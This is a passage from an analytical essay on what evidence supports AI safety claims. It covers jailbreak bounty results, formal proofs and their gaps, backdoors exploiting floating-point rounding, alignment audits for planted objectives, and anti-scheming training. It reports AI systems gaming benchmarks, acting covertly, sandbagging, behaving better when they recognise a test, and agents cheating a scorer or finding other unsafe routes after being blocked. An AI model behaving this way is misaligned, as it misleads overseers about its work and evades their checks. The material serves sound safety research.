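Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that outsiders found one universal jailbreak of the first generation. The table shows that further attacks on a new implementation of the same design produced four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every question. Participants reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find.

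The production version faced about 1,736 hours of attacks, and in a trial on real traffic it flagged 0.05% of requests. Its rate of high-risk vulnerabilities was the lowest of the four, and the paper calls its robustness the strongest. That may be true, but the counts of jailbreaks and vulnerabilities are small. If it were only as robust as the first-generation design, 198,000 queries would have about a 32% chance of producing no jailbreak that answered every question, and about a 12% chance of producing no more than one high-risk vulnerability. These calculations treat queries as independent, which favors the paper's claim. Anthropic also changed the prizes and replaced four of the questions before testing the last two versions.

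The two-stage filter's clean record looked more convincing. At the first-generation rate, there would be only about a 4% chance that 569,000 queries produced no jailbreak that answered everything. But according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The calculation applied only to attackers like those in the programme, and these experts were better at finding jailbreaks.

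### What made the attacks informative

Anthropic chose not to change the filters during the demo, which made its results much easier to interpret. If it had patched each weakness as it appeared, participants would have spent their 3,700 hours on several different systems, and only the hours after the last patch would be direct evidence about the final one. Redwood's contractors also attacked versions that stayed the same, so their times before and after training can be compared.

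In both cases the attackers wrote their own inputs, and many had a financial reason to try hard. But paid attackers look for whatever earns them money. Redwood's instructions led contractors towards borderline cases of injury. Participants in Anthropic's first programme could earn the full prize with answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had no financial reason to look for more harmful ones.

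A success criterion set beforehand prevents the developer from redefining failure after failures are found. It also lets critics object before they know the result, as Willison did on the day the demo opened. Redwood's early rule for excusing some misses was harder for visitors to apply because it depended on what the story-writing model understood.

If nobody has broken the system in a demonstration, a count of attempts lets readers put a bound on the system's failure rate. Without that count, "nobody has broken it" could mean that experts attacked it for a thousand hours or that it was open for an afternoon and hardly anyone visited. Hours and queries are both imperfect measures of effort, because a program can send thousands of poor queries in an hour and an expert may need only a few good ones. It is better to report both and describe the attackers.

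Developers also need to publish the failures. Ziegler and colleagues included randomly selected examples of successful attacks, which let readers judge how serious the attacks were. A company testing filters against weapons questions can't safely publish the answers, but it can report how many questions each attacker got past the filters and how long the attacks took to develop.

Readers still have to trust the developer's account of all this. Palisade, which builds demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers and the public, has tried to make its work easier to check. In the talk *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, Volkov observes that language model researchers commonly publish transcripts of only selected runs. Palisade instead uses an independent provider to record every call to a model, so its researchers can't alter the record afterwards. They keep all of each experiment's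 data in the same repository as the code, and software automatically builds the charts and the paper from that repository.

Someone who doubts a figure of 13% on a chart can then trace it back to the individual scores and the original exchanges with the model. According to Volkov, a critic who had attacked one of Palisade's studies in a widely shared thread withdrew the claim after seeing the data. These practices would help with the imagined filter, though they don't make an artificial set-up more realistic. If the filter's developer logged every request and shared the log, an outsider could check whether the ten jailbreaks in the demonstration were the only ones he had tried, provided he hadn't tried others with logging switched off.

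## What does a formal proof guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Someone more skilled may still break a filter that many people have failed to break, as outside experts did with Anthropic's two-stage version. A formal proof can rule out a whole class of attacks at once, but it guarantees that the system has the specified property only if the proof's assumptions hold. This applies both to theorems about filters and to theorems about AI debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge.

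The guarantee for erase-and-check, for example, assumes that the underlying filter flags the original request and that the attacker only adds tokens, up to a fixed number. An attacker who knows this will try to break one of these assumptions instead of trying strings the guarantee covers.

### Three gaps between theorem and world

A correct proof can still fail to protect anyone. The property it establishes may not be the one people want (a *specification gap*). Its description of the users, attackers or physical surroundings may be wrong (a *model gap*). Or the system people run may differ from the one the proof describes (an *implementation gap*).

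In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a failure by an AI coding agent that involved both a specification gap and a model gap. They asked the agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that files each value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made the store six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test. But the benchmark generated its values by a predictable rule, and the new version used that rule to recalculate them on request instead of storing them. Nobody had specified that a store must keep what its users put in it, and real users' values don't follow a rule as the benchmark's did.

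A machine-checked proof would not have solved either problem, because it could only have confirmed that the program met the written requirements in the environment the benchmark described. A proof can close what Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap, where a program passes its tests but breaks its written requirements on some input the tests missed. A sound proof closes this gap because it covers every input the model allows.

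Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that the specification and model gaps are closed. People often discover what they want only when they see a system do something else. For example, a company may realise that refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid out a four-figure refund. The environment can also change, such as when a software update leaves a program with less memory than its designers assumed. Krentsel and colleagues count differences between a program's source code and its running behaviour as part of the model gap. Those differences deserve their own name, the implementation gap, because developers can choose their hardware and software but can't control what users and attackers do.

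Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the specification misses something important, a 5% chance that the model of the environment is wrong, and a 1% chance that the running system differs in an important way from the one in the proof. If the deduction is correct, the system does what people want unless at least one of these problems occurs. The probability that it does what people want is therefore at least 100 − 10 − 5 − 1 = 84%. It may be higher, since a false assumption doesn't always lead to harm. Checking the specification more carefully might raise the 84%, but rechecking the deduction won't, because the calculation already assumes it is correct.

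### A certificate for an image classifier

An attacker can usually make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers proposed many defences that seemed to work until someone found a stronger attack. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that a method called randomised smoothing resists every sufficiently small change, whatever the attack.

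The method turns an ordinary network f into a smoothed classifier g. To label a picture x, the smoothed classifier adds random noise to every colour value, asks the network to label the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. Its answer is the label that the network gives most often. In symbols,

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c)

Here ε is noise drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, separately for each colour value. Write p₁ for a lower bound on the probability of the most common label and p₂ for an upper bound on the probability of any other. The theorem says that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every picture within a distance R of x, where

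R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels at least 90% of the noisy copies "junco". No other label can then have a probability above 10%, so R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

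To see why, imagine all the possible noisy copies as a cloud around the original picture. When an attacker changes the picture, the cloud moves by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues asked which network, of all those that label 90% of the original cloud "junco", would do so for the smallest share of the moved cloud. It turns out to be one whose boundary between labels is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. If the change has length L, the share that this worst network labels "junco" is

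Φ(1.28 − L / 0.5)

where Φ converts a position back into a probability. At a length of 0.32 the share is still 74%. It falls to 50% at 0.64, and beyond that another label can win. Every other network does at least as well, which is why the theorem needs no assumptions about how the network works. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because the worst network is consistent with them.

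The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which each run from 0 to 1. Most image files divide that range into 255 steps. A radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change any one value by 163 steps, or any thousand values by 5 steps each. Brightening all 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by one step is a change of length 1.5. The certificate therefore doesn't cover this brightening, which nobody would notice, even though it covers a bright dot that anyone could see. The label may well stay the same after the brightening, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

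The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the bird is a junco. A smoothed classifier can give the same wrong label throughout the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues therefore measured how often the classifier's labels were both correct and certified on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They chose the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | Right when nobody attacks | Right, and certified to that radius | Noise level σ |
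|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

At the time, no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet, where random guessing would score 0.1%. But about half the pictures had no useful guarantee at a radius of 0.5. Certifying larger changes took more noise, which lowered ordinary accuracy.

Nobody can calculate exactly how often a large network will label a noisy copy "junco". Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, so every certificate depends on an experiment. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 noisy copies and the network labels 920 of them "junco". If the true probability were 0.9 or lower, a count of 920 or more would occur at most about 2% of the time. The developer can therefore claim a probability of at least 0.9, and a radius of 0.64, with more than 95% confidence. If he certifies many pictures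 at 95% confidence, up to one attempt in 20 could produce a radius that is too large. He can make such errors as rare as he likes by taking more samples and requiring a higher level of confidence, but he can't rule them out.

The sample size also limits the radius. If the network labels all of 100 noisy copies "junco", the lower bound on the probability of that label is 97%, which gives a radius of 0.94. If it labels all of 100,000 copies "junco", the radius is about 2.0.

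This is a very good experiment because the developer generates the noise himself, so the trials are independent and come from the distribution that the theorem describes. The theorem then extends his result from random noise to deliberate attacks, which he can't sample.

### Networks that failed after verification

Another way to get a guarantee is to run a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to a given input alters the label a trained network assigns to it. A *sound* verifier never certifies a network that lacks this property. Most verifiers model a network as though it used exact arithmetic, but computers run networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each calculation.

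In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker could use rounding errors to defeat a verifier's guarantee. They dimmed an ordinary picture until a verifier called MIPVerify could only just certify that no small alteration would change the network's label for it. They then used the verifier's calculations to find the altered picture that came closest to changing the label. Finally, they adjusted that picture's colour values by up to two parts in ten million until rounding errors made the running network give it a different label, even though it was still within the range the verifier had certified.

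These pictures lie so close to the verifier's limit that an ordinary user would probably never come across one. An attacker who controls every pixel can search for them, but needs to know how the network will be run, because different ways of computing the same network produce different rounding errors.

Some verifiers allow for rounding, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough. Those verifiers correctly bound what the network would output in exact arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues call theoretical soundness. A user needs practical soundness, meaning correct bounds on what the network outputs on the machine that runs it.

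The difference arises partly because the result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of addition. In a common format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, because the computer can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it down to 2⁵³. If the computer calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead, it gets 1. Graphics chips split long sums among many processors and may add the parts in a different order on different runs. A verifier that assumes one order can miss the results of another, even if it tracks the rounding carefully.

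To show that this could matter, Szász and colleagues built artificial neurons whose weights form sums of this kind. They attached these neurons to a network that reads handwritten digits, so that an unexpected result would switch on a backdoor that makes the network give wrong answers. With one of these backdoors, running on a graphics chip, the network read 98.11% of test digits correctly when it processed them ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

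Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on networks with different backdoors. All ten configurations missed the backdoor that responded to a change in numerical precision. Three other backdoors responded to the order in which numbers were added. All ten found the easiest of these, four found the intermediate one, and none found the hardest. Szász and colleagues attribute the four detections to luck.

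A single missed backdoor refutes the claim that every network these verifiers certify is safe wherever it runs. It is weaker evidence that a certified network from an honest developer is unsafe, since an honest developer has no reason to build in neurons like these. The hardest backdoor also never activated in any of the eight set-ups that Szász and colleagues tried. They think a verifier should have caught it anyway, because listing every order in which a complicated system might add its numbers is very hard. That is a fair demand of anything called a guarantee, and it matters most for a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from someone it doesn't trust.

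Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier, but they expect one would need strong assumptions about how the network will run. If a developer fixes the hardware, the precision and the order of additions in every sum, some existing methods become sound as long as they follow the same order. The developer would then have to verify the network again after any change that affected the order, even to how many inputs it processes at once. Jia and Rinard suggest using networks with whole-number arithmetic, which avoids the problem.

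Randomised smoothing is less exposed, because its theorem holds for any network, even one that behaves randomly, and the developer samples the network as it actually runs. The developer must still sample under the same conditions in which customers use the network, and computer-generated noise only approximates a true bell curve. Erase-and-check has a more obvious weakness, because its proof requires the filter to classify the same text the same way every time. A request that scores 0.5001 on one machine and 0.4999 on another could get past a cut-off of 0.5.

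### Guaranteed Safe AI

The proofs so far cover one picture or one request at a time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for guaranteeing how an AI system affects the outside world. A world model describes the effects of the system's actions mathematically, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

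Suppose an AI system helps to run an electricity grid. The world model would describe how power flows when someone opens or closes a switch, and the specification might be that no line carries more than its rated load. The AI system would propose a switching plan, and the verifier would approve it only given a proof that, according to the world model, no line will overload.

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. Ideally, the public would decide how much risk is acceptable.

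Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case for this approach with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Testing can also miss a planted backdoor, which is practically impossible to find without knowing the trigger, and an AI system may behave well because it recognises a test. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

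Their example of careful testing, if anything, overstates what the test shows. They write that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But at a rate of exactly one per million, a car would still drive a million miles without an intervention 37% of the time, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about three per million. Their bridge example is a less convincing argument for proof, because structural engineers use their models to estimate how much a bridge can bear and then leave a margin for error, rather than proving that it will never fall.

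Critics have attacked almost every part of the proposal. Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes formal methods in general and maintains Hypothesis, a widely used program that tests software on random inputs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

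Hatfield-Dodds criticises a related proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, for machines that synthesise DNA and prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics add that in 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

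Supporters reply that a world model can be vague as long as it isn't wrong. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that nothing will boil. They suggest showing that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, without simulating the whole body. They accept that such a cautious check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

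This answers the objection about detail but not the one about truth. No proof within a vague model can establish that the model leaves out nothing dangerous, because that is still a claim about biology. For example, proving that a virus can't enter human cells wouldn't show that a DNA sequence is harmless, because the sequence might code for a bacterial toxin. Supporters have also described a more modest aim for DNA machines, in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and engineers prove that the machine can't make any others. That seems much more achievable, because the proof only has to cover what the machine can make, and biologists make the biological judgements.

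The specification is similarly difficult to write. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "misinformation", and a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone shows it out of context. Supporters concede that natural language is too open-ended for this approach, so the approach isn't a good way to make chatbots safe. They intend it for areas scientists already understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, where the specification can simply list states the system must avoid. Engineers can also prove something easier, that the AI system never puts the grid in a state from which a simple backup controller couldn't recover.

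Verifying the AI system itself looks hopeless for now. Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that treating those parameters as exact numbers would make any conclusion irrelevant, and the planted backdoors are evidence for this. Supporters largely agree about the size of the problem and propose leaving the model unverified. Instead, the model would have to supply a proof with each plan, and a much simpler program, called a gatekeeper, would check the proof before allowing the plan. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so this answers most of the objection if the world model and the specification are good.

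Critics also ask how anyone would know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. A user who reaches a chatbot over the internet has no way to tell. Supporters suggest tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic signatures, which would help, although someone would still have to inspect the hardware. They also want to monitor the running system and switch to the backup if the world model's predictions start to fail. The guarantee is conditional, and monitoring is a way to find out whether its conditions still hold. This answers some critics' objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

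Hatfield-Dodds also objects to proposals to replace generally capable AI with verified software written by AI. He likes the software but thinks machine learning will outperform it at many tasks, so people will keep using machine learning and still have to deal with its risks. Supporters say that Guaranteed Safe AI was never meant to solve the whole problem, and that securing critical infrastructure would still be very valuable. The two sides are closer than their language suggests, and mainly disagree about how many important dangers arise in settings that people can model well. The name "guaranteed safe" is misleading for a method that covers only those dangers.

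### What happens when agents meet a gatekeeper

Researchers have tried simpler versions of these ideas on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools or controlling robots. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify or enforce safe plans, and found no system that formally guarantees safety for a whole task.

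Specification was the main obstacle. On one benchmark, language models translated plain English descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Many of the others were still grammatical, so a verifier would have accepted them as input and might have proved something irrelevant.

Blocking unsafe actions one at a time can also leave a system neither safe nor useful, even when nearly all of them are blocked. In a study of agents that carry out transactions, safeguards stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When a safeguard blocked one unsafe route, the agents often found another.

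This result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest certainty rating, meaning that further research is likely to change the figures substantially. The translation result is also limited to particular models on one benchmark, and better models may already score higher. Even with better models, though, a specification can be grammatical but wrong, because a grammar checker has no access to what the user meant.

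### When AI systems write the proofs

Formal proofs used to take more work than most developers could manage, but this has changed quickly. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, after mathematicians had tried for more than three centuries. In August 2026, a team of AI agents from Anthropic translated the known proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument.

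The agents took 11 days. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group that helped build the platform the agents used, says that is more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

A reader can trust the result without reading all 13 million lines, because Lean checks the steps. The reader still has to confirm that the agents proved the right theorem and didn't add an assumption to make it easier. Anthropic reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that a separate program matched its final statement to the one already in Mathlib. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a grant to formalise the theorem himself, reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code and that it passed the same kind of comparison.

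Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was sound, so he says mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about Fermat from the work. He does think it shows a great deal about what AI systems can now formalise. Anthropic has since described a case in which the mathematics was new. One of its models improved a longstanding bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, from 41.6% to 67.2%, and produced a formally verifiable proof. Two of the company's mathematicians and two outside experts examined the paper.

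Five days after Buzzard's post, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a very short, bogus proof of the theorem as correct. The company had found a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The bug is little reason to doubt Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had accepted on other grounds, or Anthropic's long proof, which follows the published argument.

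A bug like this would matter more for a safety proof that an AI system wrote, because often nobody would have an independent reason to believe the conclusion. And if developers reward the system for every proof that the checker accepts, it could earn the reward by finding a bug in the checker. Running a second checker, written by different people, would make this much harder.

Even with a perfect checker, Fermat's Last Theorem is close to the easiest possible case for formal proof. The theorem is about numbers, so there is no environment to model and no system to run afterwards. Its statement takes one line, and people outside the project had already written it in Lean, whereas nobody has a one-line statement of what a safe chatbot does. Making proofs easier to produce mostly helps with the evaluation gap, the only gap proof could close. Krentsel and colleagues expect the scarce resources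 to be human judgement about what people want and realistic tests of whether a system provides it.

Making proofs easier to produce should still make AI systems safer in some ways. Krentsel and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, as a real program with a formal proof of correctness. Developers could use AI to write many more programs with such proofs, including the ones that limit which files and networks an AI agent can reach. A rule that an agent must not open a certain file is much easier to specify than a rule that it must not cause harm, and a proof that the agent can't open the file is useful.

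AI systems that prove theorems could also help people find mistakes in a specification. Before anyone built the key-value store, its designers could have used such a system to check whether a program that stores nothing could satisfy the written requirements, and they would have learned that it could. Krentsel and colleagues note that people often find it easier to judge a particular behaviour than to state a general rule, so the designers would probably have seen at once what was missing. However, someone would first have had to think of checking for such a program.

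## What can a controlled experiment establish, and where does it fail?

Nobody has a specification of honesty that a proof could use, but researchers can still measure whether a chatbot lies less often after they apply a technique. A controlled experiment is the best way to find out whether the technique caused the change, provided the design rules out other explanations. It is much less useful for systems that don't exist yet, which many safety researchers worry about most.

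### What each part of the design rules out

If harmful answers become rarer after a company installs the imagined filter, the cause may be the filter, but it may also be a change in the chatbot, the users or the graders.

A *baseline* shows whether the same result would have happened without the technique being tested. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted separately how often a filter blocked a harmful prompt and how often the model behind it refused. In one realistic setting, the filter blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 prompts and the model refused another 34 to 44. Crediting the filter with all of these would more than double its contribution. Even 28 may overstate what the filter added, because the model might have refused some of those prompts too.

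*Random assignment* prevents systematic differences between the groups before the experiment starts. If the company turns the filter on for customers who ask for it, those customers may be more careful and have fewer harmful conversations anyway. If the company assigns the filter at random, the groups initially differ only by chance, and a statistician can calculate how large those differences are likely to be. When no people are involved, the developer can often avoid such differences by running the same requests through both versions.

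Graders who know that the filter was on may judge a borderline answer more leniently, so a good experiment hides the condition from them, which is called *blinding*. Participants are harder to blind because they usually notice whether they have an AI assistant.

An *ablation* removes one part of a technique to see whether the result depends on it. Suppose the filter is combined with a warning in the chatbot's instructions, and together they halve the number of harmful answers. If removing the filter doesn't raise that number, the developer has no evidence that the filter is needed. Ablations can mislead when two parts do the same job, because removing either one changes nothing.

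A *held-out test* uses cases that nobody used while building the technique. It checks that the filter has learned more than the quirks of its developer's examples. If the developer uses the results to choose between versions, the test is no longer held out, because he will have picked the version that happens to do best on those cases.

*Repeated runs* show how much of a result is luck. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same recipe can produce a better filter in one run than in another. If two runs of the same recipe differ by five points, a three-point lead over the baseline is weak evidence that the recipe is better. Testing one trained filter on ten times as many requests measures that filter more precisely, but it doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

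Finally, a *plan fixed in advance* prevents the developer from choosing his main result after seeing all the results, as when he searches twenty categories of harm for one with a perfect score.

### Searching for a planted objective

An alignment audit is a search for objectives or habits that a model's developers did not intend. Auditing methods are hard to test on ordinary models because nobody knows what there is to find. Samuel Marks and colleagues solved this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by planting an objective in a model. They used the mistakes made by reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers taught the model about many of these mistakes and trained it to exploit some of them. It then exploited others too, which suggested it had picked up a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

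Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three found the objective. The fourth did not, and it could only send the model prompts, without access to its internal workings or training data.

Blinding was essential because an auditor who knew the objective could easily have read it into ambiguous evidence. The game showed that people with enough access can find a planted objective in a model like this one. It is weaker evidence about which methods were responsible, since the successful teams used several, and about the value of access, since only one team lacked it.

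The game also had no benign model, so it could not measure how often the same methods raise false alarms. Suppose one model in twenty has a hidden objective and an audit detects three-quarters of them. If the audit also flags 20% of benign models, only about 16% of the models it flags have a hidden objective. If it flags 1% of benign models, about 80% do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later game about models that deliberately underperform on tests. That game included benign models so that false alarms could be measured.

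*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. The investigator audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 audits per set.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The most useful addition, a tool that used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Adjusting the target's activations to make it more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit.

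Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the investigator, because it used them too little, could not pick out the useful output, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A developer who had tested only the tool would have overestimated how well the audit would go.

The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A behaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training could be harder or easier to find than either kind. *AuditBench* also lets the investigator make ten guesses and counts an audit as successful if any is right, so it doesn't penalise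 false alarms.

### When a model recognises the test

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues), an experiment on a method intended to prevent scheming. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

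This design uses each model before training as its own baseline, and the tests were unlike the training tasks. The results would be good evidence if models behaved the same way in tests as elsewhere, but a model that realises it is being tested may behave well for that reason.

An example with invented numbers shows how badly this could distort the result. Suppose o3 originally recognised 20% of the tests, and acted covertly in 0.4% of those and 16.2% of the rest, for an overall rate of 13%. Now suppose the training taught it to recognise every test and changed nothing else. The measured rate would fall to 0.4%, as it did in the experiment, but the model would still act covertly 16.2% of the time when it thought it wasn't being tested.

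Schoen and colleagues looked for this effect in the models' written reasoning, which often mentioned that the situation might be a test. These mentions could accompany good behaviour without causing it, so the researchers also edited the reasoning to make the model either treat the situation as a test or take it to be real, then let it continue. Covert actions became rarer when the model thought it was in a test and more common when it didn't. The researchers concluded that they could not rule out that recognising tests was part of the reason covert actions fell.

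The intervention shows that recognising a test affects behaviour, but not how much of the fall it explains. Comparing only the cases in which neither version of the model mentions a test may not settle this, because training may have changed which cases those are, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The cleanest solution would be tests that no model can distinguish from real use, but these get harder to build as models improve.

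### What does a better score show?

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents research ways to mitigate ten failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again.

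The score for each benchmark is the share of the safety gap that the method closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, and the researchers set that mean to zero if the score on any benchmark did not improve. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

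The experiment had good safeguards. The agents never saw the test questions, and each had to describe its method in writing before seeing the result. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents did not know about.

Chen and colleagues also had a team of agents work on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, with only one benchmark as the target. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On a second prompt injection benchmark it closed 2.0%, and on a third it made the model worse (−11.9%). A reader who saw only the first figure would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

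Benchmarks from several sources make this less likely, but a model with a higher score doesn't always misbehave less. For deception and prompt injection, the researchers audited models produced by methods from different places in the ranking. In these audits, an AI system invents new scenarios to draw out the bad behaviour, then rates the worst thing the model did from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Deception audit | Prompt injection audit |
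|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One-tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In the audit, the winning method moved the model 86% of the way from its original prompt injection rating to a perfect 1. On deception, it moved the model only about 28% of the way, although Anthropic reports that the agents' best method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. The two scales aren't equivalent, so the percentages needn't match, but it would be a serious mistake to read "82% of the deception gap closed" as "82% less deception". One method near the bottom of the ranking had a slightly positive benchmark score but made the model more deceptive in the audit.

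"Deception" also has a narrow meaning here. The benchmarks test whether a model under pressure will state something it otherwise treats as false. Chen and colleagues regard obeying an instruction to lie as a different mechanism, and deliberately chose held-out tests that involve the same mechanism as the training target. For power seeking, the held-out test was unseen games from a collection the agents were already using. The tests therefore support claims about specific behaviours in new settings, and are much weaker evidence about deception or power seeking in general.

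Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The instruction-following score still fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten passed because the test was too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that the models are as capable as before.

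Refusing more requests is another easy way for a model to look safe. In a longer run on a larger model, the agents' best attempt scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best attempt that passed scored 21.6. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model more likely to show that it had noticed the audit. That check depends on signs in the conversation, and the untrained models gave almost none, so a model that noticed the audit without showing it would pass.

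Chen and colleagues used ablations to find out which parts of the set-up the agents needed. On sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap with everything available and 17.1% when they couldn't read one another's results. But agents with a prepared literature review and no internet access closed 29.4%. The researchers ran each condition only once, and they say that results vary by more than these differences when a condition is repeated. The ablations therefore give little evidence that any part matters.

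As a human baseline, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, their proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods averaged 85% over several runs. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, luck would make the top score about 8 points too high. That is too small to explain a 65-point lead, but the agents' chance to learn from each attempt might explain much of it.

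Some agents tried to exploit that luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those 39 an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. This is the same problem as in the best-of-ten demonstration, except that an AI system rather than the developer makes the repeated attempts.

Anthropic's research blog post on the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title omits "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better.

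A benchmark is an even weaker guide when someone is trying to defeat the safeguard. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports that many published defences that did well on fixed test sets failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### A trial that surprised the experts

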